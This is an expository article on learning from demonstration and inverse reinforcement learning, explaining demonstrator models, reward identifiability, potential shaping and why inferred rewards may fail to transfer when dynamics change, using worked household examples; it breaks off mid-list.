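# What demonstrations and inverse reinforcement learning cannot convey to an agent

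## Demonstrations, rewards and two ways to learn from them

Learning from demonstration is a family of machine-learning methods in which an agent, such as a robot or a computer program, learns a behaviour from recordings of someone else performing it. Researchers also call it imitation learning or apprenticeship learning. It suits tasks that people do easily but find hard to specify. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives walking and driving as examples, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) adds cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Hardly anyone who can scramble an egg could write down a numerical score that is highest exactly when a robot has scrambled one well.

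A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions, and the demonstrator is the person or system that produced it. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, stresses that the record includes each situation, the action taken and the situation that followed, but not how much the demonstrator valued any of them. A learner can respond to this omission in two ways. In behavioural cloning, it ignores values and copies the actions. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), it uses the actions to infer a reward function, a set of numbers that would make those actions sensible, and then pursues that reward itself. According to Rawat and Rust, the largest published application of IRL is in Google Maps, where engineers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

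### Carrying a cup of tea

Both approaches describe a task mathematically as a Markov decision process (MDP). A small household example has all the parts of an MDP.

A robot has to carry a cup of tea from the kitchen to a table in the next room. It can go straight across a rug, which is quick but might trip it, or go round by the hallway, which is slower but safe. The *states* are the situations the robot can be in: in the kitchen, on the rug, in the near half of the hallway, in the far half, and two in which the task is over, with the tea on the table or on the floor. The *actions* are the moves it can make. The robot has a choice only in the kitchen, where it can take the rug or the hallway; everywhere else it carries on along its route.

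The *dynamics* specify how likely each next state is after the robot takes an action in a given state. Here, a robot that continues across the rug reaches the table 95% of the time and spills the tea 5% of the time, while taking the hallway never causes a spill. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

The *reward function* $R$ attaches a number to each transition from one state to the next. Let delivering the tea earn 10, spilling it cost 20, and every other transition count for nothing. A *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards worth less than earlier ones. The agent's aim is to maximise the expected discounted sum of rewards, or return:

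$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$.

A *policy* assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to each state. Its *value* is the return the agent can expect from following it. The hallway takes three steps, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the value of that policy is $0.81 \times 10 = 8.1$. Crossing the rug takes two steps, so its value is $0.9 \times (0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 20) = 7.65$. The hallway policy is therefore optimal. A robot that crosses the rug has a *regret* of 0.45, the value it loses under the true reward compared with the best available policy.

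Planning also needs the optimal Q-function, $Q^*(s,a)$, which is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. In the kitchen, $Q^*$ is 8.1 for the hallway and 7.65 for the rug.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a good policy, usually by trial and error. In learning from demonstration, the engineer has no reward function but has recordings of a person doing the task, such as carrying tea.

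### Copying the actions

Behavioural cloning treats the recordings as a set of worked answers. The engineer cuts each demonstration into pairs of a state and the action that the demonstrator took there, and then chooses a family of policies, today usually a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$. Training adjusts the parameters until the network gives the recorded actions as high a probability as possible:

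$$\max_\theta \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i).$$

After that the robot acts by feeding its current state into the network and carrying out the action that comes back.

This is supervised learning, the same procedure that trains a program to label photographs. It needs no reward function and no knowledge of the dynamics, and, as Rawat and Rust note, it does not assume that the demonstrator's actions were good. If the person always takes the hallway, the robot learns to do so too. If the person crosses the rug one time in five, a network that fits the data well will cross it about as often.

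In states that no demonstration covers, the policy's output depends on how the network extends the pattern it has fitted. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) includes among its comparison methods the crudest form of imitation, which fits no pattern and simply repeats the recorded action in any state the demonstrator visited and picks an action at random in every other. A neural network handles unvisited states more sensibly, but it learns only from pairs of states and actions, and nothing in them shows which feature of a state prompted the action.

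### Inferring a reward, then planning

In their survey, Arora and Doshi (2018) define inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as modelling another agent's preferences from its observed behaviour, which avoids having to specify its reward function by hand. The formal problem, which goes back to Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), is to find the reward functions that would make an observed policy optimal.

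In the tea example, suppose the learner knows the dynamics and knows that delivery is worth 10, but doesn't know the penalty $c$ that the demonstrator assigns to a spill. The rug is worth $8.55 - 0.045c$ and the hallway is still worth 8.1, so the two are equal when $c$ is 10. If the demonstrator acts optimally and takes the hallway, $c$ must be at least 10. The learner picks a value that satisfies this condition (many do, since different rewards can produce the same behaviour) and passes it to a planner or a reinforcement learning program, which works out what to do.

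Realistic tasks have too many states for anyone to solve such inequalities by hand. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm shows how the two stages fit together. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, with unknown weights. In their driving task, the features were the car's lane and the distance to the nearest car in that lane.

1. From the recordings, compute how much of each feature the demonstrator accumulates on average, with later steps discounted. Abbeel and Ng call these totals the feature expectations.
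2. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute the same totals for it.
3. Find the weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin. This is the inverse step, a guess at what the demonstrator is pursuing.
4. Use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, compute its totals and add it to the collection.
5. Repeat the previous two steps until the margin is negligible.

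At the end, the designer can choose one of the collected policies or let the program mix them so that the mixture's totals match the demonstrator's as closely as possible. The recordings can be short. For each driving style, one author recorded a single two-minute demonstration in a simulator, which gave 1,200 samples at ten per second. One style was to hit as many other cars as possible. A reward function in this sense describes what somebody is pursuing without implying that it is worth pursuing.

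Inverse reinforcement learning takes more work than copying, and it requires either the dynamics or a simulator. Abbeel and Ng gave several reasons for using it. They wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could state the weights for trading off following distance, speed, distance from the curb and pedestrians, and frequent lane changes. Replaying a recorded drive would not help either, because the traffic is different every time. They argued more generally that the field of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward function, rather than the policy, is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", and if that is right, the agent should learn the reward.

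The tea example illustrates each of those adjectives. A policy must list an action for every position in the house, while the reward is just two numbers. If someone bumps the robot off its usual path, it can use the reward to plan again from wherever it ends up. If the family moves house, the old list of actions is useless, but the two numbers may still apply.

Ng and Russell proposed IRL both for acquiring skilled behaviour and for finding out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. Behavioural cloning cannot do the second, because it does not produce a reward function.

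### Models of the demonstrator

The learner in the tea example could infer the person's reward only because it assumed that the person acts optimally. Every IRL method needs some assumption about how a demonstrator with a given reward function will behave. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption the behavioural model and find that most current algorithms use one of three such models.

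The simplest demonstrator is the *optimal* one, who only takes actions with the highest $Q^*$. Ng and Russell worked with this model. It is brittle because a single unusual choice can determine the inferred reward. If a person takes the hallway nineteen times and the rug once, and the delivery reward is fixed at 10, the only spill penalty that fits all twenty trips is exactly 10, which makes the two routes equally good.

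A *Boltzmann-rational* demonstrator can take any action, but takes the better ones more often:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\big)}.$$

The positive number $\beta$ sets how closely the behaviour tracks value. When $\beta$ is near zero, the demonstrator chooses almost at random, and as it grows, the behaviour approaches the optimal. Papers often call $\beta$ a temperature, although it works as the inverse of one. Most importantly, the formula makes an error less likely the more value it loses. With a spill penalty of 20 and $\beta = 1$, the gap between the routes is 0.45 and the demonstrator takes the hallway about 61% of the time. With a penalty of 100, the gap is 4.05 and the demonstrator takes the hallway about 98% of the time. Given $\beta$, a learner can therefore use the frequency of each choice to estimate how much the person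 minds a spill, whereas the optimal model would give only a lower bound.

The *maximum causal entropy* demonstrator also behaves randomly, for a different reason. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is: it is zero when one action is certain and highest when all actions are equally likely. This demonstrator maximises the usual return plus a bonus for the entropy $H$ of their own choices,

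$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Big( R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha\, H\big(\pi(s_t)\big) \Big)\right],$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of the bonus. Nobody needs to believe that people enjoy being unpredictable. Gleave and Toyer explain the bonus as a device that lets the algorithm treat imperfect actions as random mistakes, so that every possible recording has some probability and no single slip rules out all the sensible rewards. The word "causal" means that the bonus covers only the demonstrator's choices, given what they could know at the time. A bonus for the entropy of the whole sequence of events would also pay for luck in the surroundings, and would favour the rug simply because nobody can be sure how crossing it will end.

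The policy that maximises this objective has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann one, with $1/\alpha$ in place of $\beta$ and a "soft" Q-function that counts future bonuses as well as future rewards. In the original tea example, the two models give identical predictions because there is only one choice to make. If we widen the near half of the hallway so that the robot can walk on the left or the right with equal success, $Q^*$ does not change, and a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with $\beta = 1$ still takes the hallway 61% of the time. A maximum causal entropy demonstrator with $\alpha = 1$ now takes it about 75% of the time, because the hallway leaves it two equally good options. Skalse and Abate consider this humanlike, and compare it to a traveller who prefers a direct train to a slightly faster route with connections that could be missed.

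Economists derived the same formula from a different assumption. In their model, each action carries a bonus that varies from moment to moment and that only the demonstrator can see. The demonstrator always takes the action with the highest total, bonus included, and never randomises. Kang proves that, for suitably scaled bonuses, this model and the maximum causal entropy model predict exactly the same choices, so an observer could not tell which is true from any number of recordings.

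With any of these models, a learner can either choose the single reward function that fits best or keep a range of candidates. Bayesian IRL keeps a range. It starts with a prior probability for each reward function and multiplies it by the probability that a demonstrator with that reward function would have acted as recorded. The resulting distribution gives some weight to every reward function compatible with the evidence.

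### Three things a demonstration might convey

People who record demonstrations want different things from them. The most modest goal is for a robot to do what the person did in the same situation, such as bringing the tea the same way when the kitchen, rug and hallway haven't changed. A policy is enough for that, whether the robot got it by copying or by planning.

A harder task is to act in a new situation, such as when boxes block the hallway or the family has moved. The robot then has to do what the person would have done there, or something as good. Economists often need to predict behaviour in new situations too. Rawat and Rust describe how Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has varied so little that past purchases give almost no direct evidence of what buyers would do under a lower one. A team of economists instead estimated the preferences behind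 the purchases and computed how buyers with those preferences would respond to tax rates that Denmark had not tried.

The third possible request is to learn what the demonstrator wants, as an end in itself. Someone may need to know how much the demonstrator minds a spill to decide whether a cup with a lid is worth buying, or to judge whether the robot is pursuing the right goal.

Success at one of these does not guarantee success at another. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm need not recover the demonstrator's true reward function. They prove that the resulting policy performs nearly as well as the demonstrator by that unknown reward, in the environment of the demonstrations and provided that the chosen features can express the reward. That is enough to get the tea to the table. Skalse and Abate make the same distinction. They write that whether the inferred preferences are the demonstrator's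 real ones does not fundamentally matter when IRL is used for imitation, but is crucial when the purpose is to understand the demonstrator. Anyone who claims that demonstrations cannot convey something therefore has to say which of the three this affects: behaviour in the same situation, behaviour in a new one, or knowledge of what the demonstrator wants.

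## Different rewards that produce the same behaviour

Someone who always carries the tea by the hallway may dread a spill, enjoy the hallway or dislike the rug, and more recordings of the same trip will not show which. Skalse and Abate formalise this ambiguity by treating a behavioural model as a function $f$ that takes a reward function and returns the policy the demonstrator would follow. An observer cannot distinguish two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ when $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$. This relation sorts all possible reward functions into groups, and a learner can at best find the group that contains the true one. If that group has more than one member, the reward function is only *partially identifiable*, meaning that even unlimited data would leave several candidates possible.

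Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe what a learner could infer from an endless recording of a demonstrator. Suppose every state keeps recurring and the demonstrator sometimes takes each action there. The observed frequency of each action in a state then approaches its true probability, and the observed frequencies of the next states after each action in a state approach the true dynamics. In the limit, the learner knows the policy and the dynamics exactly, so more recording cannot remove any remaining uncertainty about the reward.

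The simplest reward that fits any behaviour is a constant. If every state gives the same reward, every policy earns the same return, so every policy is optimal, including the demonstrated one. (The reward has to continue after the task ends, or a nonzero constant would favour longer or shorter routes, depending on its sign. A reward of zero everywhere avoids the problem.) *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) points out that no number of experiments can rule out the zero reward. An agent with zero reward is indifferent between all actions, so it may behave exactly like an agent with a goal. An algorithm that always recognised the indifferent agent would therefore have to misjudge the other one, and the paper's definition of success does not require a learner to recognise indifference.

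### A test for whether a reward fits

Ng and Russell's 2000 paper gave an exact condition for a reward function to make a policy optimal. It covers problems with finitely many states and one reward per state. In Amin and Singh's notation, the policy $\pi$ is optimal exactly when

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

Here $R$ is the list of rewards, one for each state. $P_a$ is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the agent takes action $a$, and $P_\pi$ is the same table for an agent that follows $\pi$. With $I$ as the identity matrix, the inverse $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}$ equals the sum $I + \gamma P_\pi + \gamma^2 P_\pi^2 + \dots$, which adds up the discounted probabilities of the agent being in each state over time. Multiplying this sum by $R$ gives the value of each state under $\pi$. The first bracket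 compares the expected value of the next state under the policy's action with the expected value under $a$. The condition requires that no single change of action leads, on average, to a better next state.

A small building shows how little this demands. Room A leads through doorway B to the goal G. There is also a detour from A through rooms D and E to G. The only choice is at A, the task ends at G, and the discount factor is 0.9. Write $r_B$ for the reward for arriving at B, and so on. The direct route is worth $r_B + 0.9\,r_G$ and the detour $r_D + 0.9\,r_E + 0.81\,r_G$. If the demonstrator takes the direct route, the condition reduces to

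$$r_B + 0.09\,r_G \ge r_D + 0.9\,r_E.$$

That is one inequality for four unknown numbers. A reward of 1 for the goal alone satisfies it, as does a reward of 1 for the doorway alone or a penalty for room D alone. Even a demonstrator who likes the doorway and dislikes the goal ($r_B = 1$, $r_G = -1$) would walk the same way.

### Potential shaping

When rewards attach to transitions, there is a general recipe for changing the numbers without changing the behaviour. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, its potential, and set

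$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This is *potential shaping*. The agent gains $\gamma\Phi$ on entering a state and loses $\Phi$ on leaving it one step later, when discounting has made the two amounts equal. Along any route these terms cancel, except for a loss of $\Phi(s_0)$ for the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does next. Ng and colleagues introduced potential shaping in 1999 and proved, as Skalse and Abate recount, that it preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics.

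Suppose that entering G in the building gives a reward of 1 and every other move gives 0. The direct route is worth $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ and the detour $0.81 \times 1 = 0.81$. If we then add a potential of 5 on B and 0 everywhere else, entering B gives a reward of $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$, and going from B to G gives $1 - 5 = -4$. The direct route is still worth $4.5 + 0.9 \times (-4) = 0.9$. The detour avoids B, so it is still worth 0.81.

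Anyone who read the shaped rewards as a description of the demonstrator would conclude that the demonstrator loves doorways and hates reaching the goal through one, and no recording made in this building could show that this was wrong.

### Any value function will do

Cao and colleagues worked out the whole set of candidates for a maximum causal entropy demonstrator with entropy weight $\alpha$. They take rewards that depend on the state and action. Given the observed policy $\pi$ and the dynamics $P$, choose any function $v$ from states to numbers. There is then exactly one reward function under which $\pi$ is optimal and $v$ is the value function:

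$$R(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

The formula follows from two facts about this demonstrator. The log-probability of an action, times $\alpha$, equals the action's soft Q-value minus the value of the state. The Q-value is the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Together these give the reward in terms of $\pi$, $P$ and the value function, of which only $\pi$ and $P$ can be observed. The rest of the proof shows that an agent with this reward has $v$ as its value function, because no other function satisfies the equations when $\gamma$ is below 1.

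Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. In a house with 100 positions and four moves from each, there are 400 rewards to find. The probabilities of the four moves at each position must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers. That leaves 100 degrees of freedom in the rewards, one for each position.

In the building, a demonstrator with $\alpha = 0.1$ who gets a reward of 1 for entering G takes the direct route about 71% of the time. If $v$ is zero everywhere, the theorem gives a reward of $-0.034$ for stepping from A to B, $-0.124$ for stepping from A to D, and zero for everything else, including arriving at the goal. A demonstrator with this reward would take the direct route equally often. The formula gives the true reward if $v$ is the demonstrator's actual value function, but no recording contains that function.

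The terms in $v$ are potential shaping again, with $\Phi = -v$ and an average over next states. Shaping is therefore the only source of ambiguity for this demonstrator and this kind of reward. Kang credits the result to econometrics, where Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that choice probabilities determine an agent's payoffs only up to a state-dependent potential. In a 2026 restatement, Kang adds that this limit holds however rich the data are.

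*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) arrives at the case $v = 0$ through learning theory. It studies a standard form of IRL that looks for the reward under which the demonstrator's return, including an entropy bonus, is closest to the best policy's. If each candidate reward is the entropy weight times the logarithm of a policy, this search is the same optimisation problem as behavioural cloning. IRL can therefore return a reward function that contains no more information than a cloned policy.

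Their paper also shows why faster learning does not help identify a single reward. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, they prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. But they scale each error by the curvature of the loss, the quantity that training minimises, so a change to the weights that leaves the loss flat counts as no error. More demonstrations therefore bring the learner closer to the right group of rewards without making that group smaller.

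### What each kind of demonstrator reveals

When Skalse and Abate let the reward depend on the next state as well, a second kind of ambiguity appears, which they call redistribution over next states. Behaviour depends only on the expected reward of each action, so the reward for one outcome can be lower if the reward for another is higher, and the reward for a transition that never happens can take any value. In the tea example, a 95% chance of 10 and a 5% chance of $-20$ make continuing across the rug worth 8.5 on average. If the reward were 8 for a delivery by way of the rug and $+18$ for a spill, the average would still be 8.5. A person who dreads spills and a person who enjoys them would therefore carry the tea in the same way. The learner in the earlier version of this example could estimate the spill penalty only because it already knew that delivery was worth 10 by either route.

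A third change is scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Skalse and Abate prove that, in a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by a combination of shaping, redistribution and scaling. They then examine how much each of the three standard demonstrators reveals about the reward function.

| Demonstrator | Changes to the reward that leave the behaviour the same | Does the behaviour reveal the best policies? | Does it reveal the ranking of all policies? |
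|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal, sometimes taking every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes | Rarely |
| Boltzmann-rational, known $\beta$ | Shaping, redistribution | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum causal entropy, known $\alpha$ | Shaping, redistribution | Yes | Yes |
| Either noisy demonstrator, unknown $\beta$ or $\alpha$ | Shaping, redistribution, scaling | Yes | Yes |

The first row covers a very large set. We can build a member of it from any new value function $\psi$ by setting the rewards so that, in every state $s$, each optimal action is worth exactly $\psi(s)$, including later rewards, and every other action is worth less, by any amount.

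A demonstrator who makes mistakes is more informative than one who doesn't. Suppose there is a third route to the building, through a garden, and the doorway, detour and garden routes are worth 0.9, 0.81 and 0.5. An optimal demonstrator always takes the doorway, and would still do so if the detour and the garden swapped values, so the recordings show which route is best but not which is second. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with $\beta = 10$ takes the doorway about 70% of the time, the detour 29% and the garden 1%. The difference in value between two routes is the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies, divided by $\beta$, so the doorway is worth $\ln(0.70/0.29)/10 \approx 0.09$ more than the detour. The frequency of each mistake therefore shows how much value the demonstrator lost by making it, which an engineer needs to know when choosing between two imperfect policies.

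All of this assumes that people make a mistake less often the more reward it loses, in the proportion the formula gives. If people err for other reasons, the frequencies don't measure how much reward each mistake loses, and the learner must also tell the demonstrator's goals from their mistakes.

An optimal demonstrator reveals even less when several actions are equally good. If two routes are equally good and the person always takes the same one out of habit, an observer cannot tell that the other was just as good. Skalse and Abate prove that an optimal demonstrator reveals the full set of optimal policies only if it takes every optimal action with positive probability.

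Demonstrations also do not reveal the scale of the reward. The Boltzmann formula contains the reward only through the product $\beta Q^*$, so a demonstrator behaves the same whether the reward for reaching the goal is 1 and $\beta$ is 10, or the reward is 10 and $\beta$ is 1. Similarly, multiplying both the reward and $\alpha$ by ten leaves the maximum causal entropy demonstrator's best policy unchanged. A careful person with weak preferences and a careless person with strong ones can therefore produce identical recordings. A learner that assumes $\beta = 1$ when the truth is 10 will infer rewards ten times too large. Skalse and Abate show that this error leaves the ranking of policies intact, so it does not harm planning. But it means the inferred rewards cannot show how strongly somebody feels, or how one person's feelings compare with another's.

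### Rules for choosing one reward

An algorithm has to return an answer, so most methods add a rule for choosing among the candidate reward functions. Amin and Singh describe earlier work as heuristics for preferring some explanations of behaviour to others. The rules favour different explanations, but none can use the demonstrations to choose between reward functions that produce the same behaviour. In Bayesian IRL, for example, two reward functions that produce the same policy give every possible demonstration the same probability, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities equals the ratio of their prior probabilities, however many demonstrations there are.

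**Maximum margin.** Cao and colleagues describe Ng and Russell's method as a linear program that finds the reward that best separates the demonstrator's policy from the alternatives. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm also maximises a margin. In the building, the margin is the difference between the two sides of the earlier inequality, $r_B + 0.09\,r_G - r_D - 0.9\,r_E$. If every reward has to lie between $-1$ and 1, the largest margin is 2.99, from a reward of 1 at B and G and $-1$ at D and E. The true reward, which is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, has a margin of only 0.09. Maximising the margin therefore favours rewards that make the demonstrator's choice clearly better than the alternative, although under the true reward it was only slightly better.

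**Sparsity.** A designer may expect most states to carry no reward and look for the candidate with the fewest non-zero entries. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour list sparsity among the structural assumptions that IRL can build in. On its own, this rule selects the zero reward. The designer can exclude that by requiring a margin, say the true one of 0.09, and then minimising the total size of the rewards, a common way to obtain sparse solutions. The smallest candidates are then 0.09 at the doorway alone or $-0.09$ in room D alone. The true reward, 1 at the goal alone, is about eleven times as large, so this method does not select it, even though it is as sparse as a non-zero reward can be. Restricting the reward to G solves the problem if the designer has good reason to believe that only the end of the task matters, but that belief did not come from the demonstrations.

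**Maximum entropy.** With an entropy bonus, each reward produces exactly one set of action probabilities, which removes the ties of the optimal model. Different rewards can still produce the same probabilities, as Cao and colleagues' theorem shows. Some maximum entropy methods do return a particular reward, because they give each recorded trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, adjusted for randomness in the environment. Cao and colleagues argue that this is like assuming a constant value function, which amounts to assuming that the demonstrator considers only the immediate reward. In the building, that assumption leads to the reward with two small penalties at A and nothing at the goal.

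Economists usually pick one action in every state, called the reference action, and assume they know its reward, often setting it to zero. Kang explains how this makes the recovered rewards unique. The action frequencies give the differences between Q-values in each state, and the reference action's known reward gives an equation for the value function with exactly one solution. Together, these determine the remaining rewards. In Rust's 1987 model of when to replace a bus engine, as Kang presents it, the reference action is replacement, and the modeller specifies its cost in advance.

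In the building, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and every reference reward set to zero, the method gives a definite but wrong result. B, D and E each allow only one move, so that move has to be the reference, and the two moves into G receive zero. If the detour is the reference action at A, the only nonzero reward is 0.09 for stepping towards the doorway. Kang calls setting the reference rewards to zero a normalisation, because the model can still fit any pattern of choices. A reference reward is evidence about the demonstrator only when somebody knows it from another source, such as an invoice for the engine. If the modeller had known that both moves into G have a reward of 1, the same calculation would have returned the true reward.

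Requiring the reward to depend only on the state leaves fewer numbers to find. According to Kang, this determines the reward up to a constant only when the dynamics rule out every non-constant potential whose effect is the same for all actions in a state. The building's dynamics allow such a potential. If B and D each have a potential of 5, the reward for every first step from A rises by 4.5, and the reward for leaving B or D falls by 5. These changes don't depend on which action the agent takes, so the altered reward still depends only on the state.

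Adversarial IRL (2017) tries to learn how to separate reward from potential instead of imposing the separation. It trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's transitions from the learner's, using a score made up of a reward term and a shaping term. Kang finds that, even with perfect training, the total score under deterministic dynamics equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities, which could also be obtained by simple counting. Splitting that score into reward and potential requires a reward that depends only on the state, deterministic dynamics, enough connections between states, data that covers those connections, and training that reaches its exact solution. If any of these conditions fails, the shaping ambiguity returns.

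### When any of the rewards will do

Much of this is harmless to someone who only wants the tea on the table. Skalse and Abate prove that when a noisy demonstrator fits the assumed model, every reward in the group ranks all policies in the same order, as long as the dynamics and discount factor don't change. A planner can therefore use any of these rewards to find a policy with no regret. In the building, the original reward, the shaped one with 4.5 and $-4$, the two small penalties and the single 0.09 all make the doorway better than the detour by exactly 0.09.

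With an optimal demonstrator, the guarantee is weaker. Ng and Russell's condition allows rewards under which the demonstrator's policy only ties with others, and these always include the zero reward. A planner given the zero reward might take the detour and lose 0.09 by the true reward. The guarantee holds if the demonstrator takes each optimal action some of the time, because an indifferent person would then have taken both routes. Otherwise the learner needs a rule for discarding rewards that produce such ties. Maximum margin does this well, even when the reward it selects differs greatly from the true one.

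A change in the environment removes the protection. Suppose the household buys a cup with a lid, so that crossing the rug never causes a spill. Under the true reward, the value of the rug route rises from 7.65 to 9, making it the best way to the table. The reward that gives 8 for delivery across the rug and 18 for a spill fits every past trip equally well, but under it the lid lowers the value of the rug route to 7.2, so the robot should keep to the hallway.

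## Whether an inferred reward still works in a changed environment

The robot with the lidded cup faces a problem of *transfer*: it has to use a reward learned in one environment to choose behaviour in another. An environment here is everything in a Markov decision process except the reward, and in most of the theory the states and actions stay fixed while the dynamics change. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define success in terms of regret. An inferred reward $\hat R$ is $\varepsilon$-transferable to a set of dynamics $\mathcal P$ if

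$$\max_\pi V_P^\pi(R) - V_P^{\hat\pi_P}(R) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } P \in \mathcal P.$$

Here $V_P^\pi(R)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ under dynamics $P$, measured by the demonstrator's true reward $R$ plus the entropy bonus, and $\hat\pi_P$ is the policy a planner would choose for $\hat R$ under $P$.

Economists have long had a version of this worry. Cao and colleagues trace it to Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when government policy changes, so a new policy alters the patterns that economists fitted under the old one.

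### A locked door

Suppose someone locks doorway B in the small building. An agent in A that heads for B pushes against the door and stays in A. Under the true reward, pushing earns nothing and the detour is still worth 0.81, so the agent should take the detour.

The table compares four rewards that agreed in the open building. Each reward assigns a number to every state and action, and the planner maximises the plain return.

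| Reward that fits the open building | Value of pushing for ever | Value of the detour | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for entering the goal (the true reward) | 0 | 0.81 | Detour |
| Shaped: 4.5 for heading to B, $-4$ for going from B to G, 1 for going from E to G | 45 | 0.81 | Push |
| 0.09 for heading to B | 0.9 | 0 | Push |
| $-0.034$ for heading to B, $-0.124$ for heading to D | $-0.34$ | $-0.124$ | Detour |

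With the shaped reward, each push earns the agent 4.5, and with a discount factor of 0.9 an endless series of pushes adds up to 45. In the open building, the agent gained the 4.5 once and lost it again on leaving B. Now it never enters B, so it never loses what it gains. The last reward in the table gives the right behaviour only because its two penalties happen to make waiting worse than walking.

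This is consistent with the theorem that potential shaping preserves the best policies under any dynamics, because the theorem applies when the reward also depends on the next state. With such a reward, the shaping term for a failed push from A back to A is $0.9 \times 0 - 0 = 0$, and the agent takes the detour. A reward stored only by state and action has no separate entry for a failed push. It contains the average shaping term under the old dynamics, in which heading for B always succeeded.

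Storing a reward for every transition does not solve the problem. Nobody pushed a locked door during the demonstrations, so the recordings do not limit the reward that could be inferred for a failed push. The total for pushing forever is ten times the reward for one failed push, so if that reward is above 0.081, pushing forever is worth more than the detour, which is worth 0.81.

### Small changes can matter as much as large ones

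Skalse and Abate prove that, under any of the three standard models of the demonstrator, no learner can guarantee that a reward inferred from a single environment will transfer to another. For any change in the dynamics, some pair of rewards produces the same behaviour before the change but has different optimal policies after it. This holds even when the change is arbitrarily small and affects only one state. They also measure how much two rewards disagree, on a scale where the maximum, 1, is the distance between a reward and its negative. Whatever the demonstrator does, at least two rewards that fit its behaviour are at distance 1 from each other under the new dynamics.

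They remark that this may be surprising, since one might expect a small change in the dynamics to do little harm. The tea example shows how it can happen. With a 5% chance of a spill, a false reward of $-41.5$ for delivering the tea by way of the rug and 958.5 for spilling it averages 8.5, the same as the true reward. If the rug wears a little and the chance of a spill rises to 6%, the true average falls to 8.2, while the average under the false reward rises to 18.5. The robot then switches from the hallway to the rug, at a regret of 0.72. A smaller change in the dynamics would need a more extreme pair of rewards to have the same effect, but this analysis sets no limit on their size.

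A change in the discount factor causes a similar problem. Skalse and Abate prove that if the planner's discount factor differs at all from the demonstrator's, shaping no longer cancels and the learner again has no guarantee, except in environments where actions never affect the next state. Suppose the building's door is open but the planner uses a factor of 0.95 instead of 0.9. Under the shaped reward, the direct route is worth $4.5 - 0.95 \times 4 = 0.7$ and the detour about 0.90, so the agent takes the detour. Under the true reward, the direct route is worth 0.95.

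These are worst-case results. They establish that the rewards that fit include a bad one, but not that a learner will pick it. Skalse and Abate discuss a more probabilistic version, in which the true reward is probably simple or sparse and the learner prefers rewards of that kind. Even a crude limit on the size of rewards can help. If a designer can rule out any reward larger than 20 in size, redistribution can raise the value of the worn rug to at most 7.76, and the robot stays in the hallway. Making the reward depend only on the state and action is of limited help, because it still allows the kind of shaping that made the agent fail at the locked door.

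### Watching the same person in another environment

Observing one trip through the locked building would be enough to rule out the shaped reward. A person who earned 4.5 for every push would stay at the door and keep pushing, so a person who walks around by D must have a different reward.

Amin and Singh built a theory on this idea that divides the ambiguity in IRL into two kinds. *Representational* ambiguity is between rewards that lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment. For optimal demonstrators and rewards that depend only on the state, such rewards differ only by a constant or a positive multiple. Amin and Singh compare choosing between them to choosing between dollars and cents. *Experimental* ambiguity covers everything else, and a suitable new environment can remove it.

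Their example is a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may get a reward only at x, or also a smaller one at a square y that lies on some of the shortest paths. Moving the walls can show that y has a reward too. In another maze, x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent goes to y, which limits how much more x can be worth than y.

If an experimenter can set the dynamics freely, a short procedure recovers the whole reward, up to a constant and a multiple:

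1. Pair off the states and let the agent either stay in its current state or switch to the partner. Its choice shows which of the two is worth more. Repeat with the winners until one state remains, and find the worst state in the same way.
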